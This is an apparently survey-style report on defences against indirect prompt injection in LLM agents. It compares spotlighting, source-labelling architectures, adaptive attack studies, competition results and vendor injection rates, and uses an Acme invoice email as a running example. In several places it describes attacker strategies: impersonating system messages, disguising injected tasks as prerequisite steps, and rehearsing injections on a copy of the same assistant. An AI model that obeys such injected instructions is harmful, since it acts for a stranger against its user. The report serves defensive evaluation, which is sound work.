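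FATH also tests attacks that tell the model to put the injected answer in the user's section. The attacker knew the design but not the tags. GPT-3.5 resisted all of these attacks, but 26% to 34% succeeded against Llama. A keyed hash normally proves that whoever produced a message holds a secret. In FATH, the model has every tag in its prompt, so an attacker who fools it can make it a confused deputy that puts the user's tag on the attacker's answer. In an ablation on GPT-3.5, the instructions for sorting answers mattered more than the unpredictable tags. Removing the instructions let 34% to 56% of these attacks through, while removing the unpredictable tags let through 6% to 18%.

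*Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that models obeying an injection sometimes write that they are now answering "the second instruction". Its software splits the outside text into short lines and numbers them, with the user's instruction as line 1. The model must give the line number of each instruction it carries out, restate the instruction, and then answer it. The software keeps only the answers labelled line 1. If the extra line in the Acme email were line 7, the model would label its answer with that number, and the software would delete the answer.

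On GPT-4.1, the strongest handwritten attack succeeded 98.3% of the time without a defence, 17.3% with spotlighting and 1.2% with referencing. On Llama 3 70B, spotlighting raised the rate from 96.7% to 99.1%, while referencing cut it to 1.2%. Question-answering accuracy did not fall on three small models, though some needed two worked examples in the prompt. Without these, they broke the required format and the code deleted correct answers.

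These results suggest that a model can often identify the line it is obeying, which is evidence against misreading as the only cause of injection. But the prompt includes a request for the source, and the number is right beside the line. The experiment doesn't show what a model represents about the source without that request.

A sender who knew the user's label could ask the model to begin its answer with that label, so Chen and colleagues also tested labels chosen at random for each exchange. Random labels defeat a sender who copies an old label, but they wouldn't necessarily stop one who asks for whichever label belongs to the user, as in the adaptive attacks on FATH.

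Referencing is also harder to use with agents. The referencing tests used written answers, which code can delete before anyone sees them, but an action such as forwarding bank statements can't be deleted once it has happened. The software would have to hold back every tool call until it had checked the label. Even then, a payment to a false account number would pass, because the model would be carrying out the instruction in line 1.

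### Microsoft's use of spotlighting

Zarfati (2024), one of the researchers behind spotlighting, announced it to Microsoft's customers in the month the paper appeared. Microsoft (2025) lists spotlighting among the techniques it uses internally in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It calls spotlighting a "probabilistic" defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every attempt. The company therefore designs its products assuming that some injections will get through. For example, it blocks known ways of leaking data through image links, whatever the model writes.

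At its 2025 Build conference, Microsoft announced spotlighting as an addition to Prompt Shields, its filter for injected instructions. The product may differ somewhat from the technique in the paper. Microsoft's sample output for the public preview flags a suspicious sentence and gives it a risk level and a reason, as a detector would. Microsoft also cited a fall in attack success from over 50% to below 2%, which is the 2024 paper's result on the older GPT models.

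## Carrying the source of each token through the network

Spotlighting marks are still text, and the model has to connect them with an explanation in the system message. A developer who can change the network can instead have the software send a source label with every token, which the network can use in its calculations. The software can label the Acme email's tokens as external because it fetched the email from outside. The label isn't text, so nothing the sender types can alter it.

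### Why attention has no term for the source

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table of embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. The word "forward" gets the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it. The layers then combine information through attention. At position $i$, the model compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for each position $j$ it can see, and turns the scores into weights:

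$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(a_{ij'})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. No term in the formula depends on who supplied the token. The queries and keys depend on what the model represents at each position, and most current models also rotate them by an amount that depends on position.

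The network can still infer a token's source indirectly, because role tags are tokens too and attention can find them. Edelman and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer is enough for this. But the network has to learn to do this in training, and only a few tokens in the sequence carry the information. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that such a sparse signal probably fades over a long document.

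### A learned vector for each role

Their remedy is to put the role into every token. BERT, an earlier Google model, had used a similar device to tell two passages apart. The input for token $t_m$ with role $h_m$ becomes

$$x_m = E^{\text{tok}}[t_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

where $E^{\text{tok}}$ is the usual table of embeddings and $E^{\text{seg}}$ is a new table with four rows, one each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's output. Every word of the Acme email therefore has the "data" vector added to it. The network learns the four vectors during fine-tuning, along with its other weights.

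Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, with special tokens around each field. Four kinds of handwritten injection succeeded 49.4% of the time on average, and adding vectors that mark each token's source cut this to 33.7%. When the training data also contained injections, these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time even without the vectors. The vectors still reduced the success rate of attacks that put text at both the beginning and the end of the data, from 17.1% to 9.7%. Answer quality hardly changed.

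The vectors did little by themselves, however. In a wider set of 17 attacks on the model trained without injections, adding the vectors made no difference when plain text separated the fields. When special tokens separated the fields, the vectors cut the attack success rate from 75.2% to 49.0%.

Another of their experiments changed the label but not the text. On a Llama-3-8B model trained without injections, a simple attack succeeded 35.6% of the time without the vectors and 17.8% with them. When the researchers gave the outside data the user's vector, the rate rose only to 23.6%, so about two thirds of the reduction remained. A model trained on injections depended on the label more. The same mislabeling raised the attack's success rate from 13.0% to 23.1%, above the 16.4% measured without vectors.

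In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) retested the method on six models and found no consistent improvement. On Llama-2-13B, with the same four attacks and similar training data, the average attack success rate went from 45.3% to 44.2%. They were promoting a rival method, but they trained every version the same way and chose its settings from the same range.

The result may be weak because the label agrees with the tags and the style in ordinary training conversations, so a model that ignores the label does just as well.

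### Rotating the embeddings of outside text

ASIDE, the method that Zverev and colleagues proposed, also changes the embeddings of outside text, but it does so with a fixed rotation. The network takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. The rotation adds no weights to learn, and a developer can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune the model. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained injections.

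The main measure, the separation score, uses an unrelated instruction placed in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not in the second. A separate utility score measures how often the model carries out instructions at all. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, learned vector | Separation, rotation | Utility, ordinary | Utility, rotation |
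|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The "ordinary" models were a reasonable baseline because they had special tokens around the fields and a prompt explaining which field was which. Results for the remaining two models complicate the claim that rotation does not reduce utility. Utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral 7B, although separation on Mistral rose by 44 points. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop in utility to a brittle measure, since a general comparison of answers showed no loss for that model.

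Resistance to injections also improved, but unevenly. Across the six models, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for one set of attacks hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% for the handwritten attacks that Wu and colleagues had used. On the handwritten attacks, the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B barely changed.

A rotation is reversible, so a network could learn to undo it in its first few layers. Zverev and colleagues checked for this by comparing the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B with and without the rotation. The two grew more alike over the first eight layers but never matched. With either the rotation or the learned vector, a linear probe could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level with the learned vector but stayed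 higher with the rotation.

They also ran a causal test on the trained model, removing the rotation from only the injected words and leaving the text of each input unchanged. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often, an increase that wording can't explain because the text was the same. This shows that a model's representation of a line's source can control whether it obeys that line. However, this model had learned to use the rotation, so the result doesn't establish what drives an ordinary model.

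### A bias inside the attention score

Both methods change only the input to the first layer. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes Provenance-Aware Transformers, which also use each token's source inside every attention layer.

The software gives each token a source level, or ring. Ring 0 is the operator's system prompt, Ring 1 is the model's own earlier output, Ring 2 is the user's text and anything else the operator permits, and Ring 3 is untrusted content. If $r_i$ is the ring of token $t_i$, its input is

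$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\, E_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

This is the learned vector again, with an extra factor $\alpha$. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so if the token embeddings grow during training, the source vector's share shrinks. The network can raise $\alpha$ to compensate. The larger change is to the attention score:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b(r_i, r_j)$$

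The term $b(r_i, r_j)$ comes from a table of 16 learned numbers that all layers share. At the start of the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set two of them, $b(1,3)$ and $b(2,3)$, to a large negative value and the rest to zero. Setting $b(1,3)$ this way reduces attention from the model's own output to untrusted text. Setting $b(2,3)$ this way does the same for attention from user text, so that the email's content can't spread through a later user message.

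Suppose the Acme agent is about to write its next word and can attend to only three tokens. The scores and the bias of −4 are invented.

| Token | Ring | Score | Share of attention | Score with bias | Share with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pay", from the user | 2 | 2 | 21.2% | 2 | 93.6% |
| Account number, from the email | 3 | 2 | 21.2% | −2 | 1.7% |
| "forward", from the extra line | 3 | 3 | 57.6% | −1 | 4.7% |

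The bias shifts most of the attention from the word "forward" to the user's word. But it divides the weight of every untrusted token by the same factor, about 55 in this case, whether the token is in the extra line or in the account number the agent needs. "Forward" therefore still gets 2.7 times as much attention as the account number.

Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a "physical-level separation", which is too strong. A finite bias only reduces the attention that the email's tokens receive. An email could overcome it with tokens that score 4 points higher, or with a great many tokens that each receive a little attention. An infinite bias would block the tokens entirely, but then the agent couldn't read the invoice.

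### What Zhang and colleagues measured

They adapted four open models: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, and Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion. The first stage of training used about 105,000 examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code to teach the network to use the new parts. Two extra terms in the training objective pushed the system and user vectors in different directions and kept the system vector longer than the user vector. The second stage used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injection, and trained the model to answer as if the injection weren't there.

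The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The middle column matters most because it covers the model that was fine-tuned without the new architecture.

| Test set | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | With source labels and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, same kind as the training data | 32.5% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack, text classification | 21.3% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel, text classification | 24.1% | 8.62% | 0% |
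| Math-Tutor, mathematics problems | 17.2% | 0.33% | 0% |

Fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks, and the architecture stopped nearly all of the rest. The DataSentinel set is small. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 58 injections, in which case 8.62% would be five successes. The architecture's advantage was clearest on Mistral, where attacks from PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0.03% with the labels and bias.

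These figures come from the developers themselves, and their labelling of the training data makes the results hard to interpret. In the injection examples, the document was in Ring 2 and only the injected sentence was in Ring 3, so the labels marked the attack. A real mail tool can't do that, because it can detect only that the whole email came from outside. The SEP test set comes from the same process. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the other three sets. If they put whole documents in Ring 3, the low rates are less surprising than they look, because a model that couldn't read the document would also score 0%.

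The trained models relied heavily on the bias. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the finished Llama model, the attack success rate on PI-Attack rose to 77.8%, compared with 21.3% for the undefended model. During training, the bias had probably weakened the influence of injected text so much that the model had little need to learn to resist it. The bias also wouldn't apply to an email that the software mistakenly put in Ring 2, though the researchers didn't test that case.

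Another model judged usefulness by comparing the adapted models' answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of the original model, where 50% means equal quality. The adapted models won 49.5% (SmolLM2), 48.8% (Llama), 60.9% (Qwen) and 42.7% (Mistral) of the comparisons. Fine-tuning alone gave 57.1%, 58.1%, 60.7% and 28.0%, so the architecture seems to have lowered the scores of SmolLM2 and Llama and raised Mistral's. Skipping the first stage of training left resistance to attacks almost unchanged but cut all four scores to below 30%. The comparison uses general requests, so it doesn't measure how well the models use facts from untrusted documents.

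Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers with full access to the Llama model's weights. One method, GCG, uses the network's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model obey the attacker. It succeeded 50.7% of the time with no defence, 3.2% after fine-tuning alone and 1.4% with the full design. The success rates for a second method, NeuExe, were 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%, although the paper's text gives the last figure as 0.9%. Each search ran for 2,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues reason that the attacks fail because no choice of words can change a token's ring. That is true, but words can still raise the part of the score that the bias counteracts.

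### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence of tokens with something like a table, with a column for each role and a row for each step. At every step, the model reads the next token in each input column and writes the next one in each output column. The main purpose is speed, since the model can think while it reads and reply before the user has finished typing.

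Each column has its own learned vector, much like those of Wu and colleagues, and its own position count, starting from zero. A token at step $t$ can attend to everything before step $t$ in every column. The columns therefore identify the source of each token, but the model's output can still draw on the email as freely as on the user's request.

The layout removes some of the cues that mislead ordinary models. It doesn't need role tags to separate speakers, so a tag typed into the Acme email would imitate a marker with no function. If the model wrote a line in the user's style, the line would still appear in the model's own column, which might help keep the model from mistaking its own words for the user's approval. Su and colleagues report stronger resistance to prompt injection, which they attribute to the clearer signal of which text is input and which the model generated.

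### Correct labels, pasted text and usable facts

All these designs assume the label is correct. Zverev and colleagues restrict their claims to products where the source is clear, such as a mail program that always treats emails as data. That covers the Acme email when it arrives through such a program, but not when a user pastes it into the chat window. The software would label the pasted text as the user's, and the network would carry that wrong label through every layer.

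Labels are also attached to individual tokens, but information moves between tokens. If the agent copies the extra line into its own notes while reasoning about the invoice, the copy is in Ring 1, so the bias against Ring 3 no longer applies to it. None of the test sets that Zhang and colleagues used involves an agent working through several steps with tools, where this problem would be most likely to matter.

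The designs differ in how well they keep facts usable. ASIDE's training examples include tasks that the model can complete only by reading the data, such as rewriting a sentence, so the model learns to process rotated text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bias suppresses legitimate content in Ring 3, including outside instructions that the user wants followed, as much as it suppresses injected instructions. They suggest dividing retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings. If an emailed invoice contains both the account number and the extra line, the software would have to divide the email itself, which requires the judgement about content that the labels were meant to replace.

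The evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Both Wu and colleagues and Zverev and colleagues trained theirs only on single exchanges. Larger models might use the labels better, or their existing habits might be harder to overcome. Retrofitting models of this size takes little compute. Zverev and colleagues needed no more than three hours on eight data-centre processors for each model.

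Edelman and colleagues point out that four methods reported to improve resistance to injection were not tested against typed imitations of special tokens, which fooled every commercial model they tried. The four are the learned vectors of Wu and colleagues, the separate streams of Su and colleagues, and two related proposals, one of which leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages. Wu and colleagues did test an attack that used a fake reply and imitation section headings. On the model trained without injections, their vectors reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 59.6%, so it still succeeded more than half the time even though every token carried the correct label.

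## How defences inside the model fare against attackers who adapt

Developers have mostly tested training methods, marks and source labels on attacks written without the defence in mind. A real attacker whose first email fails can write another. The rates from these tests are therefore little evidence of how well a defence works against someone trying to get around it.

### What AgentDojo measures

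Many of these tests use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four applications: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack chat workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same application gives 629 security cases. In each case, the software places the injection where the agent will read it while doing the user's task.

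A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker asked for. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

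The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that does nothing never obeys an attacker. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. The rate also depends on both a model's ability to tell who is speaking and its caution about the request, so Edelman and colleagues divided it by the rate at which the model complied with the real user.

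Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. They therefore designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at their own defences. Many researchers have instead reused the few generic attacks that came with it, so an attack success rate near zero on AgentDojo often means only that a defence stops a few published templates.

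### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 100, $P_n$ is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An agent that resists 99% of injections would probably forward the bank statements to someone who sent it a hundred versions of the Acme email. If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is still almost 10%.

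Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Differences between cases work the other way. Suppose one agent in 100 obeys every injection and the other 99 obey none. The average rate is 1%, but a hundred emails to an agent picked at random still succeed only 1% of the time. More generally, if $s_z$ is the chance of success in case $z$, and a bar marks an average over cases, then

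$$\overline{1-(1-s_z)^n} \;\le\; 1-(1-\overline{s_z})^n$$

so variation between cases can only pull the combined rate below the simple formula.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded far more often when attackers could try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38.2% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. A hundred would succeed 99.2% of the time, far above the measured rate, evidently because some cases resisted every attempt.

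If an attacker instead sends one email to each of 100,000 people, a 1% success rate produces 1,000 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The successes would probably cluster among users of the same product, because they share the same model and wording that works against one user's assistant is likely to work against many others.

### Twelve defences and an attacker with time

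*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reports attacks on 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes injections, scores the results and uses the promising injections to propose more.

Four kinds of attacker ran this loop. The first used the model's gradients to choose tokens, and the second was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. The third was a genetic search in which a language model made small changes to earlier attempts, and the fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing time.

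The table shows results for prompt marking and for training models to separate instructions from data. Meta SecAlign is a 2025 successor to SecAlign. The fixed-attack figure for StruQ comes from its developers' tests with handwritten attacks.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
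| StruQ | at most 2% | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The left column shows how many injections worked on the first try, while the right column shows how many cases ended with the attacker finding one that worked. The right column therefore doesn't mean that 96 of every 100 hostile emails would get through Meta SecAlign.

Against the trained models, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded mostly by impersonating system-level messages. StruQ's filter for imitation tokens doesn't prevent this, because a passage can claim the operator's authority in ordinary words. The models had learned to ignore many kinds of injected instruction, but still misjudged who was speaking when the attacker found a new way to sound official.

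Mistaken attribution explains less about the attacks on prompt defences. One successful attack presented the injected task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the agent already treats the injected task as part of that request. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt defences and the kinds that worked without them.

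Filters that screen text before or after the model did little better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard, though the search had the advantage of seeing the filter's confidence score after each try. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

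People were the most reliable attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favours people, since hundreds of them tried different ideas on the same problem. But it also shows that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still fail against an inventive person.

The tests used different benchmarks for different defences, so they don't show which defence is best. They also don't rule out training as a defence. The researchers point to image classifiers, where training produced real robustness once developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Guo and colleagues later trained GPT-5-Mini in roughly this way, though human attackers still sometimes succeeded against it.

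### A public competition on indirect injection

Much more evidence about current models comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

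Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. The harmful action always resembled the agent's real work. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the injection gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. Memorising what typical attacks look like would help a model little here, because there is no stolen password or strange address to notice.

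In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing that anything had gone wrong. This makes the test harder for attackers than AgentDojo but closer to what a thief would want, since a user who reads only that reply has no reason to check the log.

Other conditions helped the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to produce. A real attacker rarely knows either of these things. Dziemian and colleagues also turned off written reasoning in most of the models, to make the comparison fair to models that lack it. They call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That description seems too strong for the percentages, which average the results of beginners and experts.

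The success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could test an injection and see the reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submissions did. Similarly, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% per attempt in the competition but 4.7% on the benchmark of strong attacks. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw one on a rival's page and the other on Anthropic's would be misled.

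Meta SecAlign is a more extreme example. Its 70-billion-parameter version took part in the competition, where no model's attack success rate exceeded 8.5%. An adaptive search beat a model from the same family in 96% of cases. The competition rate is an average over everyone's attempts, while the 96% reflects what one persistent attacker can eventually achieve.

Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas. Some general strategies worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. That suggests the models share a weakness, although participants could reuse a strategy from one model on the next, which would exaggerate the overlap.

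Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also started a three-week bug bounty on production agents, which tests the model together with the software around it.

### Teaching a small model to attack a large one

Competitions are expensive, so developers would like a machine that attacks as well as people do. Reinforcement learning is the leading method, but it has trouble with the newest models. The attacking model learns by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that didn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attempts contains at least one of each with probability

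$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

With ten attempts, this is nearly 10% if $s$ is 1%. If $s$ is 0.001%, it is about one group in 10,000, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) got around this by training one small attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, against increasingly hard targets: GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases in shopping, software development and daily life. The attacker could query the target but had no access to its internals.

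| Training before the test on GPT-5.6-Terra | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Terra only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Every row has the same target. Someone who stopped after the first row would have reported that GPT-5.6-Terra completely resisted a state-of-the-art adaptive attack. A zero success rate can therefore mean that the attacker never got started, and an attack called adaptive may still be weak.

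If every attempt in every case had the same independent 18.3% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts in about 87% of cases, but it did so in only 45.0%. The attacker wasn't learning between those ten attempts, so the shortfall comes from cases in which it had little chance. It did best on software development, the part of AgentDyn it had trained on, where it succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of cases, and worst on shopping, with 31.7%.

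The trained attacker also worked on models it had not been trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, from OpenAI's newer generation, and in 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the success rate on that model to 82.3%. Someone who has trained such an attacker can therefore reuse it against other models, but developers can also reuse it to generate new attacks for training their models. OpenAI has not released its own attacker, GPT-Red.

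### The rates that developers publish

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now often include injection rates. The rates for Anthropic's models vary greatly by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. The browser figures below come from Anthropic and the others from VentureBeat, which took them from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A dash marks a combination for which this report has no figure.

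| Model and surface | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | share of single attacks, from an attacker with 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Only figures in the same row, or in the two rows on computer use, are comparable. The browser rate is not evidence that Opus 4.5 was safer than its successor, because the attacks and the way of counting differ. The results for Opus 4.6 differ greatly between surfaces. An operator who read only the coding result might let the same model control a desktop and expect it to be similarly safe.

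The safeguards in the browser test cut the attack success rate by more than four fifths, while Anthropic's earlier set had only cut it from 8.0% to 7.6%. On computer use, the attacker still had a better than even chance of succeeding after 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Protection that looks strong against one attack can therefore work much less well against an attacker who tries repeatedly on another surface.

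Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did considerably better. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best rival, Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these results for its competitors, but an outside firm built the test.

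For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if that is accurate, no successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of attack, such as the forged user messages that fooled Opus 5 in Edelman and colleagues' tests.

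A benchmark of collected attacks can also become less informative over time. Dziemian and colleagues built one from 2,679 successful attacks in the competition, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models so that it could improve them. A later model may do well on the benchmark because its training included similar attacks. Replaying the attacks is also a fixed test, however much the original attackers adapted. Gray Swan plans to write new scenarios for every round, which would partly address this.

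Later models have already replaced the ones in these comparisons, and the rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't necessarily apply to the newer models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model up to that point on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *Announcements* list Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

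### Weak tests, and what a lower rate costs the attacker

*Indirect Prompt Injections* tests how hard the standard benchmarks are to beat. A second model, called the Sanitizer, sits between the agent and its tools and is told to rewrite each tool result without anything suspicious. This simple filter brought the attack success rate on AgentDojo down to 0%, but on GPT-4o it also lowered benign utility from 83.0% to 74.1%.

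They took this mainly as a criticism of the benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's injections replaced information that the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the user's task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Fixing this and some overly strict scoring raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools on the agent and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

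The supplied attacks were also weak, so after trying AgentDojo's, the researchers tried templates that disguised the injection as harmless background information, and then a model that had information about the defence and revised its attempts up to ten times. On the Slack tasks, the Sanitizer's failure rate rose from 0% to 30.0%. The rate for PromptArmor, a filter that looks for injections and removes them, rose from 8.0% to 75.5%. *The Attacker Moves Second* allowed attackers many more attempts, which might well have pushed both figures higher here.

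The researchers nevertheless see some merit in the 30% result. More than half of the Sanitizer's failures came only in the last and most expensive stage, so getting past it took more skill and effort than getting past PromptArmor. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly concedes that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, but it deliberately leaves cost out of its definition of robustness. It argues that a defence isn't secure in the way that good encryption is if an attacker can break it with a day on a rented cluster.

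Whether the extra effort protects anyone depends on where the attacker tests the injections. If every attempt must go to the victim, a hundred strange emails from Acme might alert the user or the operator. But the attacker can often buy the same assistant, email injections to their own account, and send the victim only a version that works. The victim's operator then sees one attempt, and the success rate for first attempts greatly understates the danger.

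Rehearsal works less well if the attacker can't reproduce the victim's setup. A company's agent may have tools, instructions and a conversation that outsiders can't see, any of which can change which attacks work. A low success rate for single attempts protects such a company more, and it also helps against someone who sends the same crude injection to thousands of strangers. It offers much less protection when a thief wants the bank statements of a particular company whose agent runs on a standard product.

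## Planning the task before any untrusted text is read

Defences inside the model let it read the Acme email, then try to stop it from obeying the extra line. A persistent attacker can usually get past them. The alternative is to have the model choose the agent's actions before anything opens the email, and never show that model the email. It then can't mistake the sender for the user, because the only instructions it reads come from its principals.

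### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models: a privileged model that receives the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumed the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment", so the design has to limit the damage even when an injection takes that model over completely.

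Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models. In the Acme case, the privileged model requests the latest email from Acme. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and reports to the privileged model only that `$VAR1` exists. The privileged model then requests the payment details in `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into that request, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model requests a payment using `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the details, so the privileged model never receives any of Acme's text.

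Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model.

He also called his proposal "pretty bad". Such an assistant would be harder to build and more awkward to use, and a single bug that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats the user's entire message as trusted, so a stranger's text that the user pastes into the chat still reaches the privileged model as the user's own words.

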